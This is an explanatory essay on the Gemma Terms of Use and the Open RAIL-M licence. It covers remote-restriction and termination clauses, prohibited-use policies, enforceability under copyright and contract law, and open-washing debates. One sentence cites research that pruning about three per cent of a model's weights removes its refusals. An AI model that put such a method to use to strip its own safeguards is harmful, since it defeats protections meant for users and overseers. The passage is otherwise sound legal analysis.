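# Google's Gemma licence and its right to restrict use of the model remotely

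## Open models, open source and the Open RAIL-M licence

Gemma is a family of language models, programs that generate text, that Google released for download on 21 February 2024. The first release had two sizes, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, with roughly 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. *Gemma* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) reported that the models beat similarly sized open models on 11 of 18 text tasks. According to Google's announcement post, also titled *Gemma*, they were small enough to run on a laptop. Google gave free access through Kaggle, its site for data scientists, and the weights were also on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, as the commentary *Google ships it Gemma open LLMs and Gemini backlash* noted.

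Critics objected that Google called its Gemma models open while its terms reserved a right to restrict their use "remotely or otherwise" and bound users to a list of prohibited uses that Google could change alone. They argued that people who build on a model under those terms still need Google's permission, which open licences are meant to make unnecessary.

The clause giving Google the right to restrict use of Gemma remotely appeared earlier, in nearly the same words, in the Open RAIL-M licence, which the BigScience research project published in August 2022. Lawyers were already arguing about that licence a year before Gemma came out.

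### Weights, hosted services and licences

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, explain that training starts from random values and adjusts them until the model predicts better. A separate program, the inference software, does the arithmetic. Someone who has the weights can usually rewrite that program easily, so for practical purposes whoever has the file has the model.

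Many people use a model through a hosted service, where the company keeps the weights on its own computers and users send text to the model through a website or a programming interface. The company can therefore cut off a user's access. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned the account of a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, then running for US president, and cited its usage policies. A company cannot do this once someone has downloaded the model, because they can run it for years on a machine with no internet connection without the company finding out. Training the model to refuse some requests does not help much either, since Henderson and Lemley cite research in which pruning three per cent of the weights was enough to remove the refusals.

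That leaves the law, usually in the form of a licence. Copyright law forbids people to copy a protected work without the owner's permission, and a licence gives that permission, usually with conditions. If the permission depends on a condition and a user breaks it, the owner can sue for copyright infringement. Other promises in a licence are only contract terms, which the owner can enforce at most against people who agreed to them.

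### Why a list of banned uses is not open source

Open-source software had rules against banning particular uses long before Gemma. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, a set of tests that a licence must pass to count as open source. The licence may not discriminate against any person or group. It also may not "restrict anyone from making use of the program in a specific field of endeavor", a rule that the software company GitLab quotes in *RAIL-M is an imperfectly good start for AI model licenses* (2023).

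Neither rule has an exception for bad people or dangerous fields. A ban on medical advice shuts out even a careful hospital, and a ban on use in law enforcement shuts out the police. Shortening the list of banned uses does not help, because the test is whether the licence limits the purpose at all, however reasonable the limit. The RAIL Initiative, the group behind Open RAIL-M and related licences, answers "NO" in its *FAQ* to the question of whether its licences are open source. It still calls them "open", because people may reuse, adapt and sell the work outside the banned uses. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* records that some people at its webinar on the subject suggested the name "responsible source" instead.

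"Open model" is a much looser term that covers any model whose weights people can download, whatever the licence allows them to do next. Some open models come under ordinary open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which does not restrict what the model is used for. Others come under a company's own terms. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, warns businesses that these terms increasingly vary from model to model, with limits on commercial use, volume or branding as well as on acceptable purposes. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that sorting AI systems into "open" and "closed" is an oversimplification inherited from software. In practice, someone who downloads a model needs to know what they may do with it and whether anyone can withdraw that permission.

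### What the Open RAIL-M licence contains

RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, and the M in Open RAIL-M stands for model. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, by the RAIL Initiative, a group that started in 2019, defines a RAIL as a licence that restricts what people may do with the work and requires anyone who passes it on to impose at least the same restrictions. "Open" means that the work is free of charge and that users may relicense it, or whatever they make from it, on their own terms as long as they keep the restrictions.

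BigScience first wrote such a licence for BLOOM, its 176-billion-parameter language model. It then generalised the text so that anybody could attach it to any model, in a version dated 18 August 2022 (BigScience, 2022). According to the preamble, the licence is meant to grant rights as freely as permissive open-source licences do, while banning particular uses so that the licensor has terms to enforce if misuse occurs. It grants a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free right to copy, modify and distribute the model.

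Attachment A lists thirteen banned uses. Several cover conduct that is already illegal in many places, such as breaking any applicable law, exploiting minors, or defaming and harassing people. Others go well beyond the law. A user may not give medical advice with the model, show people its text without disclosing that a machine wrote it, or let it make fully automated decisions that damage somebody's legal rights. The last entry bans generating information for use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. The example given is predicting whether a person will commit a crime, but on a literal reading a charity that used the model to help a refugee write an asylum claim would also be in breach. The list is at least fixed, because it is part of the licence text and no paragraph lets the licensor add to it later for people who already hold the model.

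Under paragraph 4, anyone who distributes the model must include the bans "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement covers it, and under paragraph 5 they must require their own users to comply. Distribution includes running the model as a hosted service. The duty also covers derivatives, which BigScience defined broadly enough to include a new model trained on the old one's output to perform similarly. A company that turns a licensed model into a commercial chatbot may sell the chatbot under a commercial licence, the RAIL Initiative explains, but that licence must also contain the bans. The group compares this with copyleft, the open-source practice of requiring modified versions to keep the original's terms.

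Under Section 7, "Updates and Runtime Restrictions", a licensor may "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model in violation of this License". The licensor may also update the model electronically and change its output through those updates. Users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

A licensor may restrict only use that breaks the licence, and the text does not describe how it would do so. A plain file of weights has no connection to the licensor. The licensor could cut off customers of its own hosted service, or ask a site such as Hugging Face to take a copy down, but to stop somebody running the model at home it would have to identify them and go to court.

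The duty to use the latest version drew more direct objections. According to the RAIL Initiative, the drafters had emergencies in mind, where a model turns out to have a harmful fault and users ought to move to a repaired version. Some in the AI community pointed out that the sentence could also oblige users to pay for every update, even those that made the model worse, and a later variant, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped it. A commentary published by Sonar, a software company, called the update terms "in some ways the most radical clause in the license", because they give an outsider control over systems that a business is running. Its author also raised a case the licence does not address, in which a user adds a function to a model and the next official version deliberately blocks it.

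Simon Willison (2024), a developer who writes about language models, noticed the same duty in Gemma's terms on the day of release. He wrote that much of the appeal of running your own model is that nobody can break your carefully tested prompts by updating it. He then found the wording in Open RAIL-M and added a note that the clause was not uncommon.

### The case for such licences and the objections

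In *Position*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), several of whom belong to the RAIL Initiative, make the fullest case for use restrictions in licences. They argue that without such restrictions, a research team that has no lawyers must choose between releasing a model for any use and not releasing it. They add that legislation is slow compared with AI, and that a general law cannot easily take account of one model's weaknesses. For example, a translation system with a high error rate may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical documents, and its developers know this before any regulator does. They also think that licensors do not have to sue often, because companies employ legal teams to make sure they comply with the terms they accept.

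How well Open RAIL-M's restrictions work depends on whom they are meant to deter. According to the Sonar commentary, the ban on medical advice will probably have some effect, because hospitals and device makers have large compliance departments, but the ban on harassment will probably have none, because serial harassers do not read licence agreements. If so, the licence is a reasonable way to steer cautious institutions away from risky applications but a poor defence against malicious individuals.

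Some critics wanted a stronger licence. In January 2023 the lawyer Kyle Mitchell pointed out in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* that a distributor has to make the bans enforceable, which is different from having to enforce them, and that the text does not make clear who can enforce them. In his example, BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a person online. Mitchell did not know whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether the company in the middle had to, and thought he could argue the duty to "require" compliance both ways. He wrote that a licence meant to address abuse seriously could oblige distributors to enforce the terms and also let the people harmed enforce them.

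In its post, GitLab called the word "open" in the licence's name misleading, for the reason given above, and noted that the drafters had not dealt with possible conflicts between their bans and future AI laws. It still judged the licence a net benefit, mostly as a signal that developers should think about misuse when they give a model away. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run software for any purpose, called RAIL licences nonfree and unethical, as reported in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*.

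In a July 2023 essay on her site, *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*, the lawyer Kate Downing argued that the vagueness of the bans "would likely make some of these restrictions unenforceable in a court of law". She also raised copyright misuse, a doctrine under which courts refuse to enforce a copyright if its owner tries to extend it beyond its legal scope. She then assumed for the sake of argument that the terms would hold, and outlined two structures that might close the gaps in enforcement.

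Mitchell liked the repairs but disputed the premise. In his reply, *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* (2023), he wrote that American contract law has no rule that deletes vague terms. Courts routinely interpret unclear language. Very occasionally they void an entire contract for being too indefinite, but that leaves the user worse off, with no licence at all. In practice, he thought, vague terms lead companies worth suing to avoid the licensed work. The programmer Douglas Crockford said that IBM repeatedly asked him for a waiver from his licence, which required people to use his software for good and not evil.

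This seems right as far as contract law goes, but it assumes that a user needs a licence, which Henderson and Lemley doubt. They think weights are probably not copyrightable, because an automated process rather than a human author sets the individual numbers, and because the numbers are functional, like a procedure. If they are right, somebody who gets the file from a third party and never agrees to any terms may not need permission. The Sonar commentator, also a lawyer, said that this would be his first defence. Henderson and Lemley expect many use restrictions on open models to fail in court, and would rather legislatures banned the harmful uses. When they wrote, the question had not been tested in court.

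### Whether anyone tracks compliance

Almost all licences for Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable image generators, prohibit making sexual images of real people without their consent, but people have used the models to do so. Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a model creator, sued over such images in August 2024. In 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

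There is little research on compliance. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1 per cent had RAIL-type licences and 61.5 per cent had open-source licences. The paper describes RAIL adoption as growing. The number of models with RAIL-type licences did rise, from 41,700 in a January 2024 count by McDuff and colleagues to some 78,000, but their share roughly halved from about 24 per cent.

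These figures show which licence a developer chose, not whether anybody obeyed it. The 2025 paper calls tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking", an admission that carries some weight because the lead author belongs to the RAIL Initiative and has good reason to want the licences to work. Automated scanners can detect that a project contains licensed code, but they are much worse at detecting what people do with it. The alternatives are manual review and reports from the public, and a small laboratory rarely has the resources to monitor how strangers use its model. McDuff and colleagues hope that fingerprints hidden in a model, or watermarks in its output, might one day let a licensor trace a misused copy. They did not try to estimate how often users break the terms.

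## What the Gemma Terms of Use let Google do

Google released Gemma under terms it wrote itself, the *Gemma Terms of Use*, rather than under Open RAIL-M. In *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), a launch-day post on its open-source blog, Google said that the rapid evolution of AI raised questions about safety.

NVIDIA's catalogue page *Gemma 2B Base* appears to reproduce the launch text, since it contains the sentence about using the latest version that Willison quoted on release day. Google removed the duty to use the latest version in the terms dated 1 April 2024. In March 2025 it changed only the definition of Gemma, which now refers to a list of models in an appendix. The version dated 1 April 2026 refers users of Gemma 4 to a separate licence. The wording of the rules on sharing, banned uses and termination has stayed the same throughout.

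### Who has to follow the terms

A person accepts the Terms, without signing anything, by using, copying, modifying or sharing any part of Gemma, "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". In Google's view, therefore, someone who gets the file from a friend has entered the same contract as someone who downloaded it from Kaggle. An employee who uses Gemma at work also accepts the Terms for the employer, and promises to have the authority to do so.

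The Terms also cover Model Derivatives, which are modified versions of Gemma, works based on it, and any other model trained on Gemma's weights or output to perform similarly. The third category includes models made by distillation, in which engineers train a model, often a smaller one, on another model's answers. Such a model may contain none of Gemma's weights. The text that Gemma produces is not itself a Model Derivative, and Google claims no rights in it. A novelist can publish a chapter that Gemma wrote without attaching any licence, but a model trained on a large collection of such chapters to imitate Gemma falls under the Terms.

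Section 3.1 allows people to share Gemma and Model Derivatives on four conditions. They must include Google's use restrictions in their own agreement with the recipient "as an enforceable provision", a phrase also used in Open RAIL-M. They must also provide a copy of the Terms, mark any files they changed, and include a short notice file, though hosted services don't need the notice. Mozilla's repackaged version of Gemma 2 on Hugging Face, for example, includes the full text of the Terms that Google issued in April 2024.

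### The Prohibited Use Policy

Section 3.2 forbids any use that breaks the law or is listed in Google's separate *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. The policy has four headings: content that infringes somebody's rights, dangerous or illegal activities, content meant to mislead, and sexually explicit content, with an exception for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic work. Much of it concerns crime and fraud, but some entries are far broader. A user may not try to get round safety filters, which on a literal reading covers a researcher testing how easily they fail. A user also may not generate content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people", which could include an honest but unflattering job reference.

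The policy is milder than Open RAIL-M on medicine, because it bans practising a profession without a licence rather than all medical advice. It is stricter on automated decisions. Open RAIL-M bans fully automated decisions that damage somebody's legal rights. Google bans automated decisions in any domain that affects people's rights or well-being, such as employment, housing, insurance and social welfare. Google's general policy for generative AI, which Henderson and Lemley quote, limits its equivalent ban to decisions that materially harm someone's rights and are made without human supervision. The Gemma policy has neither limit, so even a decision in the person's favour would count. The ban appears, rather oddly, under the heading about content intended to mislead, so a user could argue that it covers only deceptive systems.

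In the policy's first sentence, Google reserves the right to update the policy "from time to time". The Terms contain no similar sentence about updating the Terms themselves. A copy of the policy that the software company Wind River stored in May 2026 still had the original date of 21 February 2024, so Google had probably not updated the policy by then.

Suppose Google now added military use to the policy's list of prohibited uses. A firm that downloaded Gemma in 2024 would argue that it agreed only to the 2024 list, because under section 4.8 the Agreement states all the terms between the parties and supersedes their other agreements "as of the date of acceptance". Google would reply that the Agreement includes the policy, and that the policy the firm accepted began with a warning that it could change. Google could add that using Gemma counts as acceptance, so a firm that keeps using the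 model after the change accepts the new list.

The wording seems to favour Google. The phrase "as of the date of acceptance" comes straight after the words about superseding other agreements, so the natural reading is that the Terms replace earlier agreements. The phrase does not obviously fix the content of a policy that both sides knew could change, although a court might hesitate to let one party rewrite a contract without telling the other. The firm would have a stronger case if Google changed the Terms themselves, because Google's only argument would then be the firm's continued use.

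### Restricting use and ending the licence

The end of section 3.2 allows Google, as far as the law permits, to "restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of any of the Gemma Services" that it "reasonably believes" violate the Agreement. "Gemma Services" includes Model Derivatives and hosted services that other companies run. Google does not have to prove a violation before it acts, though a court could later ask whether its belief was reasonable. A user whom Google restricted by mistake would struggle to recover any money, because section 4.4 excludes Google's liability for damages, including lost profits, unless the law requires otherwise.

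Under section 4.5, Google may terminate the licence only if the user is actually in breach, not merely because Google believes so or regrets releasing Gemma. Any breach is enough, however, whether the developer left out the notice file or used Gemma to run a scam. The section does not require Google to give a warning or time to fix the breach.

After termination, the user must stop using Gemma and delete every copy of it, along with all Model Derivatives in their possession or control. A company that spent a year adapting Gemma would have to delete its adapted model as well as the original. Under section 4.9, Google keeps its rights even if it delays using them, so a long period of inaction by Google would not protect the company.

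These powers go beyond those in Open RAIL-M in three respects.

| | Open RAIL-M | Gemma Terms of Use |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A fixed list in the licence | A separate policy that Google can update |
| When the licensor may restrict use | The use violates the licence | Google reasonably believes that the use violates the Terms |
| Ending the licence | The copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable | Google may terminate for any breach, and the user must then delete all copies and Model Derivatives |

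Any licensor has to act on what it thinks has happened, so the difference over belief matters mainly when the licensor is wrong. In that case, the Gemma terms still gave Google the right to restrict use if its mistake was reasonable, whereas Open RAIL-M gave the licensor no such right.

The licences differ more over termination. Open RAIL-M's grant is irrevocable but has conditions, so someone who uses a model for a banned purpose risks a lawsuit. If they stop, they can presumably go on using the model for everything else. Under the Gemma terms, Google can respond to a banned use by ending the user's right to harmless uses as well.

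### An example: a model for benefits decisions

Suppose a firm downloads Gemma 2 under the April 2024 Terms and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on past housing benefit claims. The firm uses the resulting "benefits model" to decide new claims. It then trains a smaller and cheaper model, called a student model, on the benefits model's answers. Google hears about this and alleges a breach.

The firm has probably broken the policy if the benefits model approves and refuses claims on its own, because the ban on automated decisions explicitly includes social welfare. If a caseworker makes each decision and the model only summarises the file, the firm can argue that it has not automated any decision.

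The allegation alone does not oblige the firm to delete anything. If its belief is reasonable, Google may restrict the use of Gemma 2 and the benefits model. Both files are on the firm's own server and Google has no connection to them, so in practice it would do this by sending a letter.

If the breach is real and Google terminates, the firm must delete Gemma 2 and the benefits model, which is plainly a modified version of Gemma. The student model is a harder case. It contains none of Gemma's weights, but Model Derivatives include models trained on output, and the Terms define output to include what a derivative produces. The training must also aim to make the new model "perform similarly to Gemma". A student model that discusses claims in fluent prose probably meets that test, and the firm would have to delete it. If the student model only reads a form and returns a yes or a no, the firm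 has a fair argument that it does not perform similarly to Gemma and can be kept.

The firm may keep the stored answers themselves, because the Terms' definition of Model Derivatives expressly excludes output. Training another student model on them would raise the same question about purpose.

The firm may also have sold the benefits model to several city councils. If so, it had to give each council a copy of the Terms, which the council accepted by using the model. Nothing in the Terms ends a council's licence when the firm loses its own, so Google would presumably have to terminate each council's licence separately. It would have grounds to do so if the councils also let the model decide claims.

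### What Google can switch off

If a firm refused to delete its copy of Gemma, Google would have little choice but to sue. Google has much more power over copies on its own computers, and it used that power in the autumn of 2025.

On 31 October 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, complaining that Gemma had made up accusations of sexual misconduct against her. She called the episode "an act of defamation produced and distributed by a Google-owned AI model". The model had also supplied links to news articles that did not exist, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*. Within hours of the letter's publication, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website where developers can try out models, as Whitwam (2025) reported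 in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*.

Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) noted that developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface. Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied and sent Pichai a second letter on 21 November. Her office's press release, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), accused the company of failing to respond meaningfully to her concerns.

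Google withdrew Gemma from everyone on AI Studio, including developers who had broken no rule. It did not need the remote-restriction clause to do this, because it ran the website and could decide which models to offer there. Anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep running them, and those copies would still have any tendency to invent accusations that they had before.

People who use Gemma on Google's servers are under different terms. In the thread *GEMMA API. Important question* on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what they were allowed to build with Gemma through an AI Studio key. The reply was that Google's API terms governed this use, because Dawid_M was not downloading the weights.

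Google also has some influence over copies that other companies host. Under section 2.2, nobody may "encourage or permit anyone else to violate" the Terms. A hosting company that knew of a customer's banned use and did nothing would risk breaching them itself, and might lose the right to offer Gemma. If Google ever uses the remote-restriction clause, it seems most likely to do so by asking a host to cut off the customer.

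### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Google would have to go to court to restrict the use of downloaded copies. Terminating the licence would be a serious threat if Google owned a copyright in the weights, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that it does, for the reasons given earlier.

One argument for copyright in model weights compares them to object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, which copyright protects even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley respond that a programmer wrote the instructions behind object code, whereas nobody writes the individual weights. A company might instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. But the United States has no separate right in databases, and Henderson and Lemley do not think that gathering whatever is available on the internet is creative enough to qualify for copyright. Copyright in the software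 that runs the model would not help Google much, since users can replace that software.

European law may be more favourable to Google. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that the *sui generis* right, which protects investment in a database rather than creativity, could cover the weights of a model and its fine-tuned versions. It leaves open whether a fine-tuned model is also a derivative work under copyright.

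None of this was settled by the summer of 2026. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reported no agreement on whether standard open-source licences can govern weights at all. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also found no settled precedent, but considered weights unlikely to be protected by copyright.

Without a copyright, Google would have to sue for breach of contract, and it would first have to show that there was a contract. The federal appeals court that covers California enforces terms that users click to accept, but not terms that are merely posted on a website. Accepting terms by using the model looks more like the second case. Google's case is stronger if there is a clear notice, such as the statement on NVIDIA's page that anyone who accesses the model agrees to the Terms, and stronger still if the site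 makes people click before downloading. But Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Someone who downloads one of those copies may never have seen Google's terms.

Even a valid contract might be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights. Courts that apply it strictly will not let a company use a contract to create a private copyright in something that copyright law leaves free. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on harmful uses have a better chance than bans on competition, since a rule against impersonating people, for example, concerns deception rather than copying. They are less confident of this if courts follow Judge Alsup, who applied a broader version of the rule in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* in 2024. Alsup sat in the federal district that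 includes Santa Clara County, where the Gemma Terms require every dispute to be heard, although one district judge's decision does not bind another.

Google's claim over student models, which are trained on Gemma's output to imitate it, looks weaker than the rest. Google disclaims any rights in that output, and Henderson and Lemley expect that a company that does so will usually have no contract claim when people use the output in ways the company dislikes.

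As far as Henderson and Lemley knew in 2025, Google had never gone to court over its responsible-use terms. They suggest that large AI companies might prefer to avoid such cases because a judge who enforced an AI company's terms could also help website owners enforce theirs. AI companies train their models on material they collect from other people's websites, often against those websites' terms. YouTube, which Google owns, forbids such collection but had taken no legal action against the companies that reportedly ignored the ban.

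## The criticism, and whether Gemma was open-washing

The earliest complaints about the Gemma terms were about the duty to use the latest version. Willison objected to it in his launch-day post, *Gemma*. The next day, in *Google ships it*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2024) called the duty weird and, like Willison, traced it to the BigScience licence. He added that StarCoder and many other popular models used a version of that licence without the duty, because open-source developers had objected to it.

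Lambert called the rest of the terms "mostly fine" and thought that researchers and companies would not mind complying. He picked out one other rule, the ban on sexually explicit content, which he summed up as "no waifus", internet slang for imaginary girlfriends.

Google dropped the duty from the Terms dated 1 April 2024, forty days after the release. Google's *Terms of Use archive* (2024) links to earlier terms but gives no reason for the change. The complaints may well have contributed, since similar ones had already changed other licences, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

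### Few objections to the remote-restriction clause

Hardly any named critic seems to have objected to the remote-restriction clause itself. Willison and Lambert both read the terms closely enough to notice one sentence about updates, but neither mentioned Google's right to restrict use.

After Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, people criticised the licence as a whole. A commenter on benchmark results posted by the Hugging Face user etemiz called Gemma "proprietary, Freeware, but not Open Source" and contrasted it with DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral. Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* covers licences that fall short of the Open Source Initiative's definition. In September 2025 he described Gemma's as "slightly janky". He had been harsher about Meta's Llama licence that April, calling it a growing liability because developers could now choose Gemma 3 and other rivals. In *Ornith-1.0*,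 published in June, Willison (2026) wrote that the Gemma terms had "afflicted" the earlier models.

Some people asked Google for a different licence. A Hugging Face user, imone, suggested one that the Open Source Initiative had approved, in a post titled *Consider using an OSI-approved license like Mistral and Phi-2*. A member of the Gemma team replied that this was "an important consideration" and promised to show the request to the rest of the team.

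Critics were silent about remote restriction probably partly because the wording was familiar from Open RAIL-M, and anyone who had worked with Stable Diffusion had probably accepted something similar. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* lists restricted usage as a consequence of breaking the Gemma, DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion licences. Google is also not known to have used the clause against anyone who had downloaded Gemma, so no developer had a grievance to publicise.

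Critics have objected more often to the kind of licence that Gemma had. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget in 2026 (*A legal minefield*) that companies' own model licences often contain elaborate use restrictions that are hard to interpret. He said this creates a legal risk that a real open-source licence does not. In *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, Gabriel Toscano (2025) said that the DeepSeek and Grok licences link to use policies on other pages, and that users struggle to keep track of what they have agreed to because the company can change those pages. His point applies directly to Google's Prohibited Use Policy.

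### What Google and the press called Gemma

Critics use "open-washing" for two practices. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative accused Meta of open-washing for calling Llama open source when its licence restricts use. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) use the term more broadly to mean taking credit for openness while withholding critical information about how a model was trained.

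Google has a good defence to the accusation that the Open Source Initiative made against Meta. In its launch-day post on licensing, Google said it was being "precise about the language", called Gemma an open model, and said the terms of such models "may not be based on an open-source license". It praised open-source licences for giving users full creative autonomy, but said their lack of restrictions could also increase the risks from malicious actors. The technical report, *Gemma*, also has "Open Models" in its title.

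Jeanine Banks, Google's head of developer relations, similarly told Fortune that the company preferred "open model" partly because its terms prohibited nefarious uses, whereas traditional open-source licences had no usage restrictions. *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma* (Kahn, 2024) reported her explanation but still called Gemma open-source in the headline and throughout the article. Other outlets used the term just as loosely. Tech Brew's headline, *Is Google rethinking its open-source AI strategy with Gemma?*, included "open-source", although the article described "open access" with "very specific terms of use".

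Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, blamed the press for this. In RedMonk's *AI* (2024), published five days after the launch, he complained that companies kept calling restricted models open source and that journalists kept believing them. He rejected the excuse that nobody had yet defined open-source AI, because a licence with limits on revenue or user numbers clearly could never qualify. He commended Google for respecting the term and thought it had shown that a company could do so and still get full credit for releasing a model. O'Grady disclosed that Google was a RedMonk customer and Meta was not.

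Lambert had reached the same view as O'Grady four days earlier. He was glad that Google had not called its release "open-source", though he would have preferred "open weights" to "open model". A year later, in Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, he called Gemma 3 open-weight and reserved "open-source" for OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

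Both men were judging the launch, so their praise is weak evidence of how Google described later versions. Google also benefited from the press's mistake. O'Grady wrote that Google lost nothing by its careful wording, and part of the reason is that Fortune and others used the more attractive label, "open source", themselves. That is not Google's fault, but many readers probably came away thinking Gemma was open source.

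### Whether "open" is misleading by itself

Some critics think "open" can mislead people even without "source" after it. Google published its explanation on its Open Source Blog. The post began by listing Android, Chromium and other open-source projects, then called Gemma "a next step" in Google's commitment to open technology. This presented Gemma as the latest in a line of open-source releases, although the post went on to say that open models are different.

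When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, the Open Source Initiative wrote in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Gemma was available to all users, since Google did not exclude competitors as Meta did, but it also came with conditions.

In October 2024 the Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition, which sets out four freedoms for users. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) summarises them as the freedom to use a system for any purpose without needing permission, to study how it works, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it for any purpose. The Gemma terms fail on the first because they ban certain uses. They also fail on sharing, because anyone who passes the model on must pass on the bans. They allow people to modify Gemma, but not to get round its safety filters.

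The definition also requires developers to disclose enough about the training data for others to understand how they built the system. This was the most disputed part. An early version called for the data itself, but the final one accepts detailed documentation where a developer cannot share the data. Critics cited in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) think this is too weak. But Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, told TechTarget that developers often cannot share their data and that a strict rule would prevent them from releasing anything as open.

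Despite this disagreement, Fontana sees a consensus among open-source developers that at least the weights must come under a genuine open-source licence. Gemma's weights had no such licence until Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a move to Apache 2.0.

Experienced users do not seem easily fooled. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Its members knew that many "open" releases fell short of the formal definitions, and argued about the missing training data, code and licence rights. They cared more about whether a model was useful and under their control. The paper concludes that critics should be more precise about what they call open-washing, since a partly open model can still help people build things. This is a fair point about hobbyists who read licences, but it does not apply to a manager who chooses a model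 after reading a headline.

Governments have since tried to replace the open/closed distinction with finer categories. In June 2026 the technology ministers of the G7 countries published a scheme with four tiers for models that are not closed. The top two tiers are for open-source AI, with or without open data, and the lower two are "open weights" and "weights available". O'Grady surveyed 68 models that May and found 40 that were not closed. None of them qualified for the top two tiers, and 20 fell into each of the lower two. Models with use restrictions can fall under "weights available", and the earlier versions of Gemma presumably belong there.

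### How open Gemma was apart from its licence

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, think a licence is too narrow a test of openness. A company could put an approved licence on its weights, which are the hardest part of a model to understand, and keep everything else secret. They therefore rate models on 14 features, including training data, code, documentation and licence. A model gets one point for each open feature and half a point for each partly open one.

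They compared 40 text generators whose makers called them open or open source. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all came in the lower ranks. Nature's *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open* (2024) printed some of the ratings.

| Model | Code | Training data | Weights | Preprint | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloomZ (BigScience) | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
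| Mistral 7B-Instruct | Partial | Closed | Open | Partial | Open |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | Partial | Closed | Partial | Closed | Closed |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Closed | Closed | Partial | Closed | Partial |

The "closed" rating for Gemma's preprint looks harsh, since Google had posted a technical report in March 2024 and the researchers later changed the rating to "partial" in their online table. In that table, Gemma 7B Instruct scored 3.5 out of 14, compared with 12.5 for OLMo, 12 for BloomZ, 5.5 for Mistral 7B-Instruct and 2.5 for Llama 3 Instruct. ChatGPT, which the researchers included as an example of a closed system, scored 0.5.

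Gemma scored zero for its licence and BloomZ scored half a point. BloomZ's weights are under a RAIL licence, but its code is under Apache 2.0. If Google had released Gemma under Apache 2.0 and changed nothing else, Gemma would have scored 4.5, still well below Mistral's model and far below BloomZ.

The scores depend on giving every feature the same weight, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say they did for simplicity. A missing peer-reviewed paper therefore lowers a model's score as much as secret training data does. A scientist who wants to know what Gemma was trained on might give the data several times more weight than other features. A company worried about losing its right to use Gemma would give the licence far more weight than one point in fourteen.

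The successor to this table, the European Open Source AI Index, covers many more models. In July 2025, its list of popular text models placed Gemma 3 at 60th out of 99. Llama 4 was 63rd, and Alibaba's Qwen was 54th. A Japanese version of Gemma 2 came last. Google's older models did much better, with T5 at 17th and BERT at 20th. Even so, the index's editors accused Google in August 2025 of open-washing BERT when it released the model in 2018. The index's *News overview* calls this the "original sin" of open-washing language models.

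On this evidence, Google did not open-wash Gemma the way Meta open-washed Llama, because it said at the launch that the licence was not open source. There is a stronger case that Google open-washed Gemma in Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's broader sense, because it took credit for openness while keeping the training data secret. Nearly every large company that released weights was doing the same.

### A survey of licences on "open" models

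Toscano, a master's student at Duke University working with the Open Source Initiative, wanted to know how developers use the word "open". In 2025 he collected data on about 20,000 Hugging Face models whose names or descriptions contained the word, though some of the results were irrelevant. He was not trying to judge which models were truly open.

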